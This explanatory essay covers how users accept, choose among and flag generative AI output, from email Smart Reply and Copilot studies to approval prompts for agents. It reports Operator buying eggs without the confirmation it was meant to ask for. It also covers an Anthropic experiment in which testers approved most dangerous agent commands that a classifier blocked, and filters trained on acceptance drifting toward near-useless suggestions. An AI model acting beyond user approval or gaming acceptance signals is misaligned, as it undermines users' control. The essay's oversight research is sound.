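# User control over unpredictable AI output: accepting, choosing and giving feedback

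## How the designs work and where feedback goes

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, code or actions in response to a request. Some outputs are offensive, embarrassing or harmful, and neither the maker nor the user knows beforehand which ones will be. Designers therefore leave part of the judgement to the user. They require the user's approval before an output takes effect, show several alternatives to choose from, and provide a button for complaints, which they expect to improve later output.

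Email is one of the longest-running examples of these designs. In November 2015 Google launched Smart Reply in its Inbox mail app, which offered users up to three short answers to an incoming message. *Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015) recalls that when Google tested the feature on its own staff, it often suggested "I love you" as a reply to workplace mail. Employees complained, and the engineers fixed the fault before the public release. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, now lists the episode. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reports that the feature assisted 10% of the replies that Inbox users sent from their phones. Early versions chose from a set of ready-made answers, but Gmail's current suggestions come from Gemini, Google's language model, and imitate the tone of the user's past mail. Agents can carry out tasks as well as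 write. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### Why nobody can screen the output in advance

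Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, gave the underlying property the name generative variability: the same request can produce different outputs, so nobody can predict the next one exactly. A spam filter, by contrast, ought to return the same verdict on the same message every time. The variation comes from the way a language model writes. Given an incoming message $o$, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. It then does the same for the second token, taking the first into account, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

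$$P(r_1,\ldots,r_m \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1})$$

Each drawn token feeds into the next step, so a small difference at the start can lead to a quite different reply. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Designers can turn it down until the same email produces much the same reply each time, but this makes the output only partly predictable, because the next email will be one that no tester has seen.

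Kannan and colleagues judged that a list of forbidden words would filter out profanity and misspellings but little else. It would miss "Leave me alone", for example, a reply they wanted to keep out even though none of its words is objectionable. They therefore allowed the software to suggest only sentences from a fixed list. To build the list, they collected frequent sentences from real email, sorted them by meaning and had human raters check the sorting. They also withheld suggestions from messages that seemed unsuited to a short answer, including those on sensitive topics.

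A closed list of replies is about as strict as advance screening gets, but it covers only a limited range of what people write. In a sample of 10 million replies of at most ten tokens, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. An assistant that isn't limited to a list will keep producing sentences that nobody has checked.

Vetting the sentences is also not enough, because a harmless sentence can be the wrong reply to a particular email. For *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) composed 132 pairs of an email and a potentially problematic reply. They took 84% of the replies, some lightly edited, from suggestions that a large commercial email provider was using in April 2019. "That's too bad" is harmless by itself, but it is a terrible reply to someone who has just had a clean bill of health from the doctor. Inappropriate output is offensive,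 harmful or socially wrong for this user in this situation, regardless of whether it is accurate or helpful.

Whether a reply seems appropriate also depends on who will receive it. Robertson and colleagues showed their email-reply pairs to 259 paid judges in North America and varied only the apparent sender of the email (a supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, parent or sibling) and the presence of a greeting and closing. Judges found the replies least appropriate when the email came from a supervisor. They would have sent 35.6% of the replies to supervisors unchanged, against 39.6% of those to parents. This gap is modest, much smaller than the gaps between kinds of reply, and the judges were rating invented emails rather than their own. Still, they rated the same words differently depending on the recipient, and a filter that checks only the reply cannot reproduce that difference. Cultural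 differences can also cause confusion. An Australian's reassuring "She'll be right!" made no sense to one of the judges.

### One email, three designs

Suppose a supervisor sends round a link to a presentation and asks an employee for an opinion. The email assistant shows three replies, all of which appear in the opening figure of the paper by Robertson and colleagues: "It was amazing!", "Got it!" and "It was terrible". The employee may well think the presentation was terrible, which would make the first reply a lie, but few employees would want to say so to a supervisor.

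The first protection is the acceptance step, where an output takes effect only if the user approves, inserts or sends it. In Gmail, tapping a suggestion creates a draft that the user can edit, and a second tap sends it. Two easily confused measures describe this step. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs shown that users accept, and the catch rate is the share of bad outputs that users reject. An employee who always sends the first suggestion rejects bad ones only by luck. A low acceptance rate does not show that users are checking carefully, because if an assistant shows three replies and the user can send only one, the rate cannot exceed a third even when every reply is excellent.

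The step also has to be visible. Some of the 15 technology workers whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed had assumed that clicking a suggestion would send it at once. Programming assistants raise the same issue. GitHub Copilot, for example, puts its code straight into the file the programmer is working on, and Weisz and colleagues suggested a separate area from which the user must deliberately copy. Designers can also change how much the user has to check at a time. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile email interface in which users can accept suggested replies to single sentences, ask for a whole message with the changes highlighted, or do without AI suggestions.

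The acceptance step protects the supervisor, who never sees a rejected reply, but not the employee, who has already read it. Robertson and colleagues distinguished the direct harm when a suggestion appears from the indirect harm when somebody sends it. One of their interviewees gave the example of a message with news of a death, for which the suggested reply was "that's great news". Declining to send that reply does little to help a bereaved person who has already read it.

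A system that offers alternatives has to be engineered so that they differ. *Computer, respond to this email* (Google Research, 2015) recounts that when researchers asked their prototype for the three most likely replies, they got three ways of proposing to meet tomorrow. The engineers therefore grouped replies by intent and showed at most one from each group. The model also heavily favoured positive replies, so they added a rule that if the top two replies include a positive one and none of the top three is negative, a negative reply takes third place. Kannan and colleagues wanted users to have "a real choice". When the team switched off the diversity component, clicks fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

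But such a rule is awkward for the supervisor's email. If software must offer an unfavourable answer alongside the favourable ones when an employee is asked about the boss's talk, it will suggest something like "It was terrible". Weisz and colleagues observed that offering several outputs makes it more likely that one will satisfy the user, but that the user has to find it.

In the remaining design, the employee reports the rude reply. According to Google's help page for Gmail, users should swipe across the suggestions and tap "Send feedback" if one is inaccurate or seems unsafe. Reporting a reply this way is explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgement such as a thumbs-down, a report or a written comment. A flag is explicit feedback that marks one output as bad, often with a reason such as "inappropriate".

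Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from a user's behaviour, such as ignoring, editing or deleting an output. Smart Reply relied on it from the start, and Miklós told users that the replies they chose, or did not choose, would improve future suggestions. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. An employee who passes over "It was terrible" may have been appalled by it, preferred another reply, or never scrolled down to it. Users never saw 22% of the distinct suggestions that Smart Reply generated in a day. One of the people Robertson and colleagues interviewed had liked a suggestion but typed it out by hand to keep a little autonomy, which a record of clicks would count as a rejection.

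### Where a flag goes

If the employee flags "It was terrible" as inappropriate, the flag can take any of four routes, and the employee usually cannot tell which.

Feedback may have no effect. The software stores the flag and perhaps adds it to a count, but no person or program ever acts on it. Google tells Gmail users that their feedback makes Gemini "more helpful and safe", but the help page doesn't explain when, how or for whom, so the promise is compatible with all four routes.

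A person may read the feedback. That reviewer can dismiss the report, remove the sentence from a list or pass the problem to an engineer, and the wait depends on the length of the queue. The reviewer may also lack the context that made the reply rude. Before business users submit feedback to Google, they are told that it should contain nothing personal, sensitive or confidential. The engineers behind the original Smart Reply could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences. Both precautions make sense for private mail, but "It was terrible" looks harmless to a reviewer who can't see the supervisor's question.

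The flag may feed a personal filter, a rule or model that hides or changes output for one user according to that user's settings or past feedback. This can be the quickest route, since a simple rule can apply from the next email onward without changing the underlying model or anyone else's suggestions. It is hard to decide how much to conclude from a single flag. If the filter blocks only the exact sentence, the employee may see "It was awful" next week. If it blocks all unfavourable opinions, it will be a nuisance when a friend asks about a film. The sensible rule would apply to emails to supervisors, so the software has to know who the supervisor is. Robertson and colleagues proposed letting users set the social context for each contact. They also warned that a system that learns from someone's past messages can carry the habits of one relationship into another. Gmail's imitation of the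 user's tone could have this problem, and it adapts to what the user has written, not to what the user has complained about.

Finally, the flag may help to change the system for everyone. The blunter way to do this is to add a general filter. Robertson and colleagues reported that, at the time of their study, Gmail suppressed all suggestions containing gendered pronouns because the software could guess a person's gender wrongly. Such a filter can take effect as soon as the developer installs it, but it removes the correct uses of "he" and "she" for every user along with the mistaken ones.

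The other way is retraining, which uses feedback data to change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and normally alters output for all users. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate an output, and use its scores to guide the training. The employee's flag becomes one of a great many examples and may or may not stop the assistant from insulting supervisors. Any effect comes only after the developer has gathered the data, trained and tested the new version and released it, which is too late for the employee's current reply to the supervisor.

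The repair of "I love you" shows the route to everyone working well. Google Research traced the fault to the training itself. The engineers had trained the model to predict likely replies, "I love you" is a very common reply in real mail, and so it came up as a safe bet whenever the model was unsure. The remedy was to weigh each reply's probability, given the message, against how common the reply is in general. In simplified form:

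$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I love you" has a 4% probability as the answer to a question about a budget and also makes up 4% of all replies. It scores 1. "Will do", with 3% for this message and 1% in general, scores 3 and ranks higher. This one change to the scoring fixed the problem for every user at once. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The problem was obvious and frequent, almost any recipient at work would have found the reply odd, and the people complaining worked for the same company as the people who could fix it. By contrast, a flag on "It was terrible" comes from a stranger and concerns a sentence that is fine in other contexts.

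### When the output acts

A reply on a screen can upset the person who reads it, but it does no further harm unless somebody sends it. Other output takes actions, such as sending an email, making a purchase or running a command that deletes files. Flagging a bad action afterwards may protect the next user but doesn't undo it, so the acceptance step matters far more for this kind of output than for a reply on a screen.

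Asking for approval at every click would defeat the purpose of an agent, so designers have to choose when to ask. The *Operator system card* describes how OpenAI did this for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It prescribed safeguards such as explicit confirmation for actions including financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. However, Operator did not always ask for confirmation. In a columnist's test that the NZ Herald published in February 2025, it bought a carton of eggs without asking, adding about US$18 in fees and tip to the price.

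Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that users approve a dot's purchase by reviewing the items and the total, selecting a card and passing a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, however, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) already describes custom rules, which let users decide beforehand what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before the dot acts. With a custom rule, the user approves a whole class of actions before there is any output to judge. An employee who lets an agent answer routine mail unaided has in effect accepted a reply such as "It was terrible" in advance, and must rely on the separate check to stop it.

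## Design guidelines and the arithmetic behind them

Long before language models wrote email, software designers had to decide whether a program should act, ask or do nothing. Eric Horvitz addressed this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). An interface is "mixed-initiative" if either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that ran alongside the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

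Horvitz drew up twelve principles, several of which anticipate designs now common in generative AI. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and refine its results. A wrong guess should cause them little trouble, and when a guess is uncertain, the software should do less but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

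The evidence for the principles was thin. Horvitz had one prototype and timing data from "several users", and did not compare people working with and without the principles. The paper's calculation of when software should step in is more durable, and applies to a suggested reply as much as to a calendar.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

There are four possible outcomes: the user either wants the suggestion or doesn't, and the software either shows it or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and weighted the values by their probabilities. Only two differences matter for the decision. The benefit $b$ is how much better off a wanted suggestion leaves the user than silence would, and the interruption cost $c$ is how much worse off an unwanted one leaves the user. If the user wants the suggestion with probability $p$, the software should show it when

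$$pb-(1-p)c>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose showing a wanted suggestion has a value of 1 and showing an unwanted one has a value of −0.2. The software should then show a suggestion when the probability that the user wants it is above 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, even if users will ignore most suggestions. This threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz observed that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task and less when the screen has spare room, while withholding a suggestion does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

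Asking first delays a user who wants the service but bothers the others less than an unwanted action would. If asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user wants the service and −0.05 otherwise, the software should do nothing when $p$ is below about 0.06, ask when it is between 0.06 and 0.43, and act when it is higher. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

The worst that LookOut was likely to do was open a calendar nobody needed. A language model can also insult somebody. Let $q$ be the chance that a suggestion is inappropriate and $h$ the harm it does on average, over and above the interruption. Every suggestion shown now carries an expected harm of $qh$, and the rule becomes

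$$pb-(1-p)c-qh>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c+qh}{b+c}$$

With $q=0.01$ and $h=50$, the expected harm is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. A fault that affects one suggestion in a hundred therefore changes the policy from showing long shots to showing only what the user will probably want. If $q$ reached 2%, the threshold would be 1 and the software should show nothing. These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on $h$. Setting $h=50$ means that one inappropriate reply cancels the benefit of fifty good ones, which seems too harsh for a clumsy joke between friends and far too lenient for a cruel reply to a bereaved client.

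Using one average $q$ for every message would be a mistake, however. Suppose the risk is 0.1% for routine scheduling and 5% for messages about illness or death. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is about 0.21 for the routine messages, and no suggestion is worth showing for the sensitive ones. This supports the decision by Smart Reply's engineers to withhold suggestions from messages on sensitive topics.

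### What the guidelines ask of designers

Twenty years after LookOut, Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers produced a broader set of rules. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers into 18. Four of these apply directly to unwanted output. Users should be able to dismiss it easily, correct it easily, give granular feedback (a judgement on one particular output) and use global controls (settings that change the system's behaviour everywhere). In an email assistant, these would mean scrolling past a suggested reply, editing it, flagging it and switching suggestions off. Under another guideline, the system should convey the consequences of users' actions. One social network in the study did this by telling users that hiding an advertisement would affect the ones they saw later. A flag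 button that doesn't show users where the flag goes does not meet this guideline.

To test the guidelines, the researchers asked 49 people with experience of user interfaces, including designers and other researchers, to look for examples in 20 popular products, such as email filters, autocomplete and voice assistants. Removing duplicates and misunderstandings left 785 examples: 313 where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, 89 that were neutral and 106 where the guideline didn't apply. The guideline on global controls was among those that products broke much more often than they followed. One evaluator, for example, found no way to customise an autocomplete feature, even in its settings.

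The evaluators found the guidelines on respecting social norms and avoiding social bias, which come closest to the problem of inappropriate output, the least clear. They often judged these two guidelines irrelevant to a product in which another evaluator had found a violation. One said that a navigation app's information could not be biased, unless users were biased against the fastest route. Another pointed out that the same kind of app was built as if everybody walked at a healthy person's pace. Designers who overlook such problems in a finished product will probably also overlook them while building one.

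Amershi and colleagues left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs and benefits. They wanted rules that an evaluator could check by looking at the interface, but the threshold for showing a suggestion is in the model behind it. That is understandable, but a product can have excellent buttons for dismissing and correcting suggestions and still show far too many that users have to dismiss or correct. The guidelines are also optional in practice, since Microsoft advises teams on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page to use a workbook to decide which ones to prioritise.

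Weisz and colleagues at IBM based their 2023 principles, which introduced generative variability, on a review of published research, and acknowledged that the principles still needed validation in real-world settings. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) did part of that work in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* and revised the set to six principles with four strategies each. They advised designers to offer multiple outputs and help users tell them apart, to let users edit or regenerate a poor output, and to collect feedback for training the system. They also told designers to assume that harm will occur, and to provide ways to report it and pass reports to someone who can act.

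In a test like Microsoft's, eighteen design practitioners at IBM examined nine commercial applications, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and the image generator DALL-E, and found 286 examples of the strategies in use. But they could not assess the strategy of testing and monitoring for harm, because they had not worked on the products and could not see how the makers had tested them. That strategy came up only later, when two IBM product teams applied the principles to their own designs and produced 102 ideas between them. Both studies are good evidence that designers can understand the advice and recognise it in products, but neither measured whether users of a product that follows the advice see or send less inappropriate output.

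The two sets of guidelines also differ on speed. Microsoft's favour quick, effortless interaction, while Weisz and colleagues recommend friction, which means slowing users down at important decisions so that they think before relying on an output. A design can follow both if rejecting a reply takes one gesture and accepting it takes more thought. The delay is worthwhile only if it stops enough bad replies.

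### Four replies instead of one

In their 2023 principles, Weisz and colleagues supported offering several outputs with a measure from programming called pass@k. A model gets $k$ attempts at translating a piece of code, and it succeeds if any attempt passes a set of automatic tests. If each attempt is acceptable with probability $a$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one acceptable output is $1-(1-a)^k$. The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one inappropriate output, $1-(1-q)^k$. Suppose that 60% of a model's replies are acceptable, 1% are inappropriate and the rest are merely useless:

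| Replies shown | At least one acceptable | At least one inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 97% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 7.7% |

Showing four alternative replies makes it almost certain that at least one is acceptable, but the user is also nearly four times as likely to see an inappropriate one than with a single reply. Each extra reply adds much less benefit than the one before, but almost the same risk. Going from four replies to eight adds less than three percentage points to the chance of an acceptable one and almost doubles the chance of an inappropriate one.

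If we use the values from the display rule ($b=1$, $c=0.2$, $h=50$) and take "acceptable" to mean "wanted", a single reply is just worth showing, with a net value of 0.02. A second reply lowers the net value to about −0.19, because it raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points but adds roughly 0.5 in expected harm. This assumes that the harm comes from seeing the reply. If nearly all of it comes from sending the reply, extra alternatives are much less dangerous, because the user can send only one. Someone who picked among four replies at random would still send an inappropriate one only 1% of the time.

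The 97% also does not mean that users find what they need 97% of the time. Automatic tests can pick out the working translation, but there is no such test for qualities like tact.

Alternatives from the same model are also rarely independent. If all four replies are copies of one another, the user has a 60% chance of an acceptable reply and a 1% chance of an inappropriate one, the same as with a single reply. Smart Reply's prototype came close to this when it offered three ways of proposing to meet tomorrow. Making the replies more varied moves both figures towards those in the table, which gives users a real choice but also makes them more likely to see an inappropriate reply.

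Correlation can also come from the email itself, because some emails are harder to answer than others. Suppose the model writes acceptable replies 90% of the time for half of all emails and 30% of the time for the other half. The average is still 60%, but the chance of at least one acceptable reply among four falls from 97% to 88%. The extra alternatives add little for the easy emails, where one reply is usually enough, and all four replies are unacceptable for about a quarter of the hard ones.

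The same clustering means that fewer people see inappropriate output, but those who do get a much worse experience. Suppose all of it arises in 2% of emails, such as those with bad news, and half of the replies to those emails are inappropriate. The overall rate is still 1%, and four replies per email still produce an average of four inappropriate ones per hundred emails. But now only 1.9% of emails come with any, instead of 3.9%, and those that do have about two each. In one in sixteen of the bad-news emails, all four replies are inappropriate, so the user has no decent alternative to choose.

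Weisz and colleagues noted that a system can generate several outputs in the background and show only the best, which keeps some of the benefit of multiple outputs without exposing the user to all of them. How well this works depends on how well the software ranks the outputs. If the ranking doesn't account for tact, the user still sees an inappropriate reply about 1% of the time.

### What gets past the user

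The acceptance step removes some of the bad output that reaches the user. If the catch rate is $r$, the share of all outputs shown that are both bad and accepted is

$$q(1-r)$$

If $q=1\%$ and the catch rate is 90%, users accept one inappropriate suggestion for every thousand shown. Out of a million suggestions, 10,000 are inappropriate and users accept 1,000 of them. With a catch rate of 50%, they would accept 5,000. Recipients see only the accepted suggestions, so a larger share of what they see is inappropriate. If users accept a quarter of all suggestions, that share is one in 250 at the 90% catch rate. Measuring the catch rate requires experiments with known bad outputs, because a developer's logs do not normally record which accepted suggestions were bad.

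A second reviewer can reduce the rate further, and the 2023 principles mention requiring several people to approve an output before anyone uses it. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and make their mistakes independently, only one output in 10,000 will have an error that both missed. Reviewers with the same blind spots will do worse, and the fact that evaluators saw no bias in a navigation app suggests that people can easily share blind spots.

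Even a perfect catch rate leaves some harm. Let $d$ be the harm of seeing an inappropriate output and $s$ the further harm of accepting it. The average harm in the display rule is then

$$h=d+(1-r)s$$

If $d=5$, $s=450$ and the catch rate is 90%, the average harm is 50, the figure used earlier. Perfect checking would cut it to 5 and lower the display threshold from 0.58 to 0.21, but not to the original 0.17. Adding friction can also lower the threshold. Suppose a compulsory pause reduces the benefit of a wanted reply from 1 to 0.8 but raises the catch rate from 90% to 95%. The average harm falls to 27.5 and the threshold to about 0.48, so the pause is worthwhile. If the pause annoys people without raising the catch rate, it makes the outcome worse.

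Users can reject an output only after reading it, which is too late to prevent some harms. The output can be offensive, or it can leak private information from the model's training data. Weisz and colleagues cited a case in which the early language model GPT-2 produced a person's full name, work address and phone number.

Users who judge outputs one at a time can also miss harms that appear only across many of them. If an image generator answers every request for a doctor with a picture of a white man, users may reasonably accept each picture. A user who wants help with fraud will approve a harmful output because it is harmful. The acceptance step relies on the user's judgement to protect the person at risk, so it fails when that person is the user's target.

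### Learning when to withhold

A system that records which suggestions people accept can estimate $p$ for the next one and hold back the least promising. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tried this on GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey while a programmer types. They measured costs and benefits in time. Checking a suggestion takes time whether or not the programmer accepts it, and so may waiting for it to appear. Accepting it saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. It is therefore worth showing only if the probability of acceptance exceeds

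$$p^*=\frac{\text{checking time}+\text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time}-\text{editing time}}$$

If a programmer spends five seconds checking a suggestion and one second waiting for it, and accepting it replaces 30 seconds of writing with ten of editing, showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the probability of acceptance is above 6/20, or 30%. The researchers could not predict these times well from their data, so they estimated only the probability of acceptance and hid suggestions that scored low. They first used a model based on the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, which sometimes prevented a suggestion from being generated. Otherwise, they used a second model to score the finished suggestion.

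The data covered about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 Microsoft programmers over two weeks, of which the programmers had accepted roughly a fifth. On sessions held back for testing, the method could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would not have needed to generate 12.9% of suggestions at all. The method would have wrongly hidden about 6% of the suggestions that programmers had accepted, which seems reasonable for removing a quarter of the interruptions. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected, but it would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

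Mozannar and colleagues calculated that the aggressive setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expected this to be an overestimate. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives about 38%. Even that increase is a poor measure of success, because programmers would accept fewer suggestions in total. The rate would rise only because the number shown would fall by a larger proportion than the number accepted. The evaluation was also retrospective, so nobody in it programmed with the filter switched on. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot, and the code editor Cursor has used a similar threshold.

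The study also found two weaknesses in using acceptance as implicit feedback. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or looking something up. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. A rejection therefore often reflects what the programmer was doing when the suggestion appeared, and ordinary usage records do not contain that information.

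The other weakness appeared when the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every point, and had the model score the fragments. When the prompt contained the start of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment for more than 60 problems came from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token. A short fragment gives the user less to reject, so a system that optimises for acceptance can end up showing suggestions that are safe but nearly useless. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may explain part of the bias.

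More elaborate learning did not help much with ordinary text. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to decide when to complete a word. In principle, such software can learn to wait after "th" for the next letter, which shows whether the user is writing "this" or "they". In simulations with an ideal user who made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion, the best learned policy scored 9.37 on a measure of time saved. A simple rule of showing any suggestion with a probability above 30% scored 9.27, and the difference was not significant.

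The researchers then timed nine people typing sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50, regardless of its length. When the researchers put rounded versions of these delays into the simulation, the best threshold fell to zero, so the software should always show its top suggestion. This follows from the display rule. Writing a character took 521 milliseconds in the simulation, so completing five letters saves about 2.6 seconds, and a 50-millisecond distraction justifies a threshold of only about 2%. But the 521 milliseconds came from a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals, and a keyboard user would save less. Chitnis and colleagues also pointed to earlier research in which users disliked suggestions that were always on, so the delay cannot be the only drawback of an interruption.

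The calculation did not include inappropriate output, and the researchers had removed sentences containing profanity from their test data. Suppose one suggestion in a hundred were inappropriate, and seeing it were as bad as losing a minute. The expected harm would be 600 milliseconds per suggestion, twelve times the harm of an ordinary distraction, and the threshold for a five-letter completion would rise from about 2% to about 25%.

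A filter trained on acceptances cannot make that correction by itself, because it estimates whether the user will accept a suggestion, not whether the suggestion is appropriate. It will learn to hide the kinds of bad output that users reliably reject. But when a user accepts a bad reply without noticing the problem, it is recorded as a success. If users catch 90% of inappropriate replies, one in ten of those in the training data is labeled "accepted", and the filter will be most likely to keep showing the kinds that users find hardest to spot.

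## Experiments on catching bad output and choosing among alternatives

Researchers can show people replies with deliberate faults and ask what they think, which tests whether people recognise bad output when they are looking for it. They can also plant a fault in ordinary work without mentioning it and record who lets it through, which tests whether people notice bad output while trying to get something else done. People have done poorly on this second kind of test.

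### Replies that people would not send

Robertson and colleagues asked. From their interviews they drew up seven kinds of problem, and they prepared 18 to 20 email-reply pairs for each. These are examples:

| Problem | Email (shortened) | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong emotion | The doctor says I'm healthy | "That's too bad." |
| Confusing | Here are the documents | "You are very special." |
| Impolite | Will you be around today? | "No." |
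| Unprofessional | Could you resend the email? | "Yup." |
| Too positive | I'll send the attachments later | "You are fantastic!" |
| Assumes a gender | I'm going to the doctor | "Let me know what he says." |
| Culture-specific | Do you want to get a coffee? | "I am down for that." |

Six judges assessed each pair with every combination of sender and greeting, which produced 9,504 ratings. The judges scored the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as appropriateness and politeness. They also said whether they would send each reply unchanged, and they could rewrite it.

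Judges found replies with the wrong emotion the least appropriate, below impolite ones, and found confusing replies less appropriate than unprofessional ones. People apparently forgive a curt answer more easily than one that ignores what the sender wrote. Judges were 5–11% less likely to send an unprofessional reply to a supervisor, coworker or mentor than to a friend, parent or sibling. When the incoming email had a greeting and closing, they were only 0.6% less likely to send a reply unchanged.

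The judges rewrote about 70% of the replies, and they were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. Impolite replies grew the most, by an average of 6.9 words. Many of the additions were apologies or thanks. Being short makes suggested replies useful, but it often makes a refusal rude, which is a problem for designers. Several people Robertson and colleagues interviewed also complained that a bare "no" sounds cold, so they would start with the suggestion and add a reason.

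The judges' scores did not always agree with their comments. Replies that assumed somebody's gender scored well, but judges raised concerns about that assumption in more than 80 of their written explanations for changes. With only the scores, the researchers would have concluded that these replies were among the least troublesome. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries less information than a seven-point scale, so it could easily miss the same problem.

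Clicks may mislead in a different direction. Before the interviews, the team examined a sample of more than 8.3 million suggestions shown to users of Microsoft's Outlook and found that those people clicked tended to be shorter and more positive than the rest. But when the judges were asked to improve effusive replies, they toned them down, and one thought "amazing" was over the top. The judges and the Outlook users were different people answering different emails, so the comparison is loose, but a system that learned only from clicks could well drift towards gushing replies that people would tone down if they stopped to think.

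The judges would have sent more than a third of the replies unchanged, even though assessing them was their whole job. These were not necessarily all mistakes, since a judge might reasonably send "I am down for that" to a friend. A professional editor who sorted the final set of pairs into the seven kinds agreed with the researchers on only 71% of them, partly because the editor thought some of the idioms and effusive replies were perfectly good. The catch rate for social faults therefore depends on whose opinion defines a fault. Experiments with dangerous commands mostly avoid this problem.

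### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use this step. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

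Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample of this size, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The same commands also went to an automated check, a classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped, from which the rest of this table follows:

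| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

According to the table, putting a person behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting that person at every command. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught 13.6%, or about 16, if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

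The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. Habit is the obvious explanation, because somebody who has approved fifty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless. But the late group may also have contained more careless people to begin with, because testers who clicked through prompts quickly would reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers saw it late.

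Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the experiment to justify using the classifier by default, instead of asking the user, in new sessions on several of its subscription plans from August 14, 2026. The description of the commands as "clearly dangerous" is also the company's own. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a fair comparison needs that number too, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

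The testers also weren't working on their own projects, as most programmers are, so they had nothing to lose by approving the deletion of files in a test environment. A programmer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and programmers at work have deadlines. It is hard to say which influence is stronger. The true catch rate in ordinary work could be several times higher than 13.6%, and programmers would still let most dangerous commands through.

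Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. If people stop reading because there are too many prompts, they may read more carefully when only a few remain, so this advice could still make sense. Auto mode partly works this way, since it returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But the experiment had no group that saw only a few important prompts, so it provides no evidence that such a group would catch more.

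### Wrong lines of code

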